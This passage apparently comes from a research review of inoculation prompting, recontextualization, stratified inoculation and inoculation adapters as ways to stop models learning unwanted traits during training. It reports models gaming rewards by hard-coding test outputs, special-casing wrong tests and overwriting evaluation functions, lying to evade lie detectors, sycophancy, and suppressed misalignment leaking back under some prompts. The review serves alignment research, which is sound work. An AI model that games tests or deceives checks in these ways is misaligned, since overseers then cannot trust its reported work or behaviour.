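| Restaurant reviews, Llama 3 8B | Judging sentiment | Rating reviews higher if they mention ambiance | 0.90 |
| Maths, Gemma 2B | Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Reddit replies, Qwen 2 7B | Persuading | Harassing | 0.69 |

In the coding task, every training solution was a hack that passed the visible test by returning a fixed value. With two of the four inoculation instructions, Qwen still wrote more correct solutions after training than before. Wichers and colleagues think it learned Python syntax and instruction-following from the hacks without learning to hack. On restaurant reviews, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data.

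Choosing the instruction was difficult. In the maths task, changing a single verb made one instruction much less effective. The correlations help developers pick candidate instructions before training, but inoculation also worked on Qwen 2, which had no instruction training and never hacked when asked to. Preliminary results suggested that the effect of inoculation may fade with longer training. Inoculation also made two of the six models more likely to misbehave when a user asked them to.

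### Changing the prompt after the model responds

Recontextualization applies a similar idea to responses the model writes during training. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a more general form of context distillation, because the developer can replace the instruction instead of just deleting it.

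1. The model responds to a prompt that discourages a misbehaviour, for example by asking it to be honest.
2. The usual reward function scores the response.
3. The developer replaces the instruction with a more permissive one, such as a request to lie, and trains on the response as if the model had written it under that prompt.

If training reinforces an honest response, the model learns to be honest even when the prompt invites a lie. If it reinforces a dishonest response, the model learns to lie when the prompt asks for lies, which should matter less for ordinary use.

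The 2026 version of the paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML, reports that recontextualization prevented models from learning four kinds of misbehaviour: tailoring chat responses to the marking criteria at the expense of quality, adding exceptions to code so that it passes incorrect tests, overwriting the function that evaluates the code, and sycophancy.

In the 2025 account's chat setting, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 responses to each request. A judge chose the best one by a crude criterion, such as the number of keywords, and the model was trained on the chosen responses. Gaming increased whenever the same prompt was used for writing and training, even if that prompt discouraged gaming. Recontextualization reduced gaming below its original level. A general instruction to overfit to the criteria worked better than one naming the exact trick, so developers may not have to predict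 every loophole.

In the coding setting, one of the three visible tests was always wrong, and the reward depended on how many tests a solution passed. Standard training therefore favoured solutions that special-cased the wrong test. Recontextualization led to less of this hacking than standard training did.

Azarbal and colleagues also tried recontextualization with GRPO. They trained a reward model using a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. The reward model learned to score undetected lies above truthful responses, and truthful responses above detected lies. All four pairs of prompts they tried gave higher true reward, which counts every deceptive response as zero, than standard training. A stronger KL penalty could also prevent deception, but it limited how much the model improved.

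With a detector that caught 95% of lies, standard training no longer encouraged deception, and recontextualization had a small cost.

| Training with the stronger detector | Deceptive responses | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 0.92 |
| Standard | 4.4% | 1.90 |
| Recontextualization | 6.0% | 1.71 |

The difference in deception is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The evidence for a loss of reward is somewhat stronger.

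Recontextualization can also make a model worse at following instructions, because some training responses don't follow the new prompt. At the start of the GRPO experiment, only 25% of responses were deceptive, but every recontextualized prompt included an instruction to lie. Recontextualization reduced instruction-following compared with standard training when the weaker detector was used, but not with the stronger one. On a separate instruction-following test, GPT-4.1-mini scored slightly lower with recontextualization than with standard training, but it showed no consistent loss of general knowledge.

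The direction of the change also matters. When the researchers encouraged misbehaviour while the model was generating responses, then removed the encouragement for training, the model learned to reward hack even with perfect labels. This would be expected from context distillation, which moves the behaviour from the instruction into the model.

### Anthropic's result in production training

Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking tested inoculation in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses to train its released models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in that study, and that Anthropic had begun using the technique to train Claude.

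The 75–90% reduction was in the broader misalignment that followed from learning to hack, not in the hacking itself. Anthropic used the same prompt to generate responses and to train on them, then tested the model with each evaluation's usual prompt. The result therefore shows that the misalignment spread much less to ordinary contexts, but it doesn't show what the model would do if a later prompt resembled the training prompt.

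An offline variant was less successful. Anthropic rewrote the prompts of existing episodes to permit hacking, then fine-tuned a model on the edited episodes. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model remained misaligned, especially when it acted as an agent.

One possible reason is that a hack written under a permissive prompt is already likely under that prompt, so training on it may mainly strengthen the link between the prompt and the hack. If the hack had some other cause, a prompt swapped in afterwards may not fully account for it. The same concern applies to recontextualization, which also changes the prompt after the response is written. But recontextualization can discourage misbehaviour while the model is writing, so the model should have fewer hacks to learn from.

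Permitting hacks during reinforcement learning also has a drawback. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for reward hacking, two Qwen models hacked in nearly every attempt while a training instruction pointed to the loophole, and almost never after the instruction was removed. But a model that hacks in nearly every attempt probably gets little practice at solving the problem honestly.

### Why does inoculation work?

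One explanation is that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising, so the model has less to learn. Suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time by default and 95% of the time when told to. If every training response is in Spanish and in capitals, the choice of language adds about 4.6 (−ln 0.01) to the loss without the instruction and about 0.05 (−ln 0.95) with it. The instruction doesn't make capitals more likely, so the pressure to learn them stays the same. Wichers and colleagues describe the instruction as removing the pressure to internalise the unwanted behaviour.

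*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal version. It treats the training signal as a reward, from which the inoculation instruction s in effect subtracts

β·[log π_ref(y|x,s) − log π_ref(y|x)]

The more an instruction raises the probability of a response, the less reward remains for learning that response. At β = 1, the reward in the Spanish example falls by ln(0.95/0.01), or about 4.6.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by teaching Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". Inoculation prompts that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them. The meaning of the instruction mattered in the insecure code experiment too, where a prompt that closely resembled a successful one but did not mention the flaws in the code failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

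The other explanation is conditionalization, in which the model ties whatever it learns to the training prompt. The trait then disappears when the prompt is removed, and wanted traits should disappear too. Because the prompt acts as a switch, a string of random characters could work just as well.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) lists the loss of wanted traits as a known drawback of inoculation prompting. Earlier experiments repeated seven inoculation set-ups to test for conditionalization, mostly with small models and one training run per condition.

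| Test | Prediction if the instruction only reduces surprise | Prediction if the prompt acts as a switch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train with an irrelevant prompt | No suppression | Suppression | Some suppression in five of the seven set-ups |
| Measure the wanted trait after inoculation | It remains | It weakens too | It weakened in six of the seven |
| Reword the instruction in many ways | Only the wanted trait remains | Both traits return | The wanted trait usually recovered, and often the unwanted one did too |

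Rewording the instruction during training may help because the model can't tie its behaviour to one fixed phrase. This worked well when the wanted trait was writing in French and the unwanted one was playfulness. A single instruction suppressed both traits, while thousands of rewordings restored most of the French and made the responses only slightly more playful. However, in the three set-ups that measured emergent misalignment, rewording removed most or all of the protection against it.

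Some inoculation instructions describe everything in the training data, including the wanted behaviour. The loss is then already low, so the model learns very little of either the wanted or the unwanted trait. Developers who measure only the unwanted trait could mistake this for successful inoculation.

Both explanations seem to be partly right. Conditionalization can't explain why the prompt's meaning mattered in Tan and colleagues' tests, and reduced surprise can't explain why irrelevant prompts sometimes suppressed traits. How much each contributes probably depends on the model, the traits and the prompt.

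Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models to study when a behaviour stays tied to its training prompt. The models covered two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. For each, they measured how much more often the behaviour appeared under the training prompt than under others. This gap tended to be larger when the training prompt had moved the original model's internal state further from its default, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

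They also changed that distance directly by training the model to respond to ordinary web text under a playful prompt as it would by default, before teaching it a behaviour under that prompt. Sycophancy learned under the prompt then spread much further, and the gap fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points. A prompt that isolates a behaviour in one model may therefore fail to do so in a model that has had other training.

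### How suppressed traits return

Leakage is the return of an unwanted trait under a prompt that doesn't ask for it. Dubiński and colleagues found it after inoculation on several datasets. Their models looked well-behaved in standard tests but became misaligned under some harmless prompts that shared features with the training instruction. A few shared words could be enough, even if the prompt meant the opposite.

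In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to claim to be Adolf Hitler when a question used a certain format. Without inoculation, it made this claim in 31% of responses to such questions. Of ten models trained with an inoculation instruction, seven made the claim at most 1% of the time when tested without a system prompt. But when the test prompt included the training instruction, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked. A different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona completely in every run, and the persona returned only under prompts very similar to that instruction, so the amount of leakage is hard to predict.

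Two features of Anthropic's training may reduce leakage. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by another model. With the training instruction in place, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% of the time after training on the other model's. After training on its own answers, it showed no misalignment under the other prompts they tried. However, a similar test with Qwen3-32B did not show this benefit.

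The other feature is written reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers from a model that had not reasoned first, and 3.1% of the time after training on answers with their reasoning. Training on those same answers with the reasoning deleted still lowered the rate to 6.3%, so much of the improvement may have come from the answers or their format.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the model's internal state before it responds predicts which prompts will cause leakage better than similarity in wording does. Prompts that put the model in a state closer to the one during inoculated training brought back more of the suppressed behaviour. The study covered two behaviours and two sizes of Qwen2.5, and its results are correlational.

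Replacing an ordinary instruction with an invented word doesn't solve the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model a new token to mark the training context. Prompts without the token could still bring misalignment back, though how much varied widely between runs.

Interventions other than inoculation can leave this problem too. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing harmless examples with the bad ones, or training on harmless examples afterwards, left misalignment that appeared in contexts resembling the bad data. Testing a model only with ordinary prompts can miss the misalignment in all of these cases.

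### Reducing leakage

If every training example carries the inoculation instruction, the model never sees the wanted behaviour without that instruction. Stratified inoculation prompting therefore gives the instruction to all examples except a small clean subset, whose responses show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These clean examples appear under varied prompts that do not request the unwanted trait.

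In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in six set-ups, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only 5% of the examples were clean, but the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of training. For example, in a run of 10,000 examples, 500 clean examples would each appear five times, alongside 7,500 others.

Leakage was lower than with ordinary inoculation in every set-up, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Ordinary inoculation did worse even with the same examples repeated equally often, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three set-ups that involved harmful advice. However, average leakage was higher than after training entirely on clean data.

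Leakage rose substantially when bad examples got into the clean subset, but wrongly inoculating clean examples had little effect. A developer should therefore leave doubtful examples out of the clean subset. Even a subset of 1% reduced leakage when the researchers repeated it often enough.

The model can still show the unwanted trait when someone asks for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to 50% of the bad responses under the inoculation instruction with clean ones. This weakened the effect roughly in proportion to the share replaced, but did not remove it.

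Inoculation adapters use a trained adapter instead of a prompt. Riché and colleagues first train an adapter on examples of only the unwanted trait. They freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data that contain both the wanted and unwanted traits. Because the first adapter already produces the unwanted trait, the second has less need to learn it. They then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

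Adapters can work when a model can't or won't follow an inoculation instruction. In one test, the training responses were in French but encoded with a cipher the model didn't know. The goal was for it to learn French but not the cipher. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned the cipher. With adapters, it learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it never saw an unencoded French word during this training. Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it on request.

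The basic version of the method produced fewer and much weaker leaks than inoculation prompting, possibly because the training prompts contained no special wording for the model to associate with the unwanted trait. It also lost more of the wanted trait on average. Two variants that adjust how strongly the first adapter acts kept more of the wanted trait, but suppressed the unwanted one less and leaked more. Across all nine set-ups, the adapter methods had the best trade-offs on average, but the confidence intervals were too wide to show how large the improvement was.

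Stratified inoculation and inoculation adapters were both tested in supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues worked with reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty that preserves the model's behaviour under a reference prompt. Reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they evaluated, and the model kept the accuracy it had gained from training.
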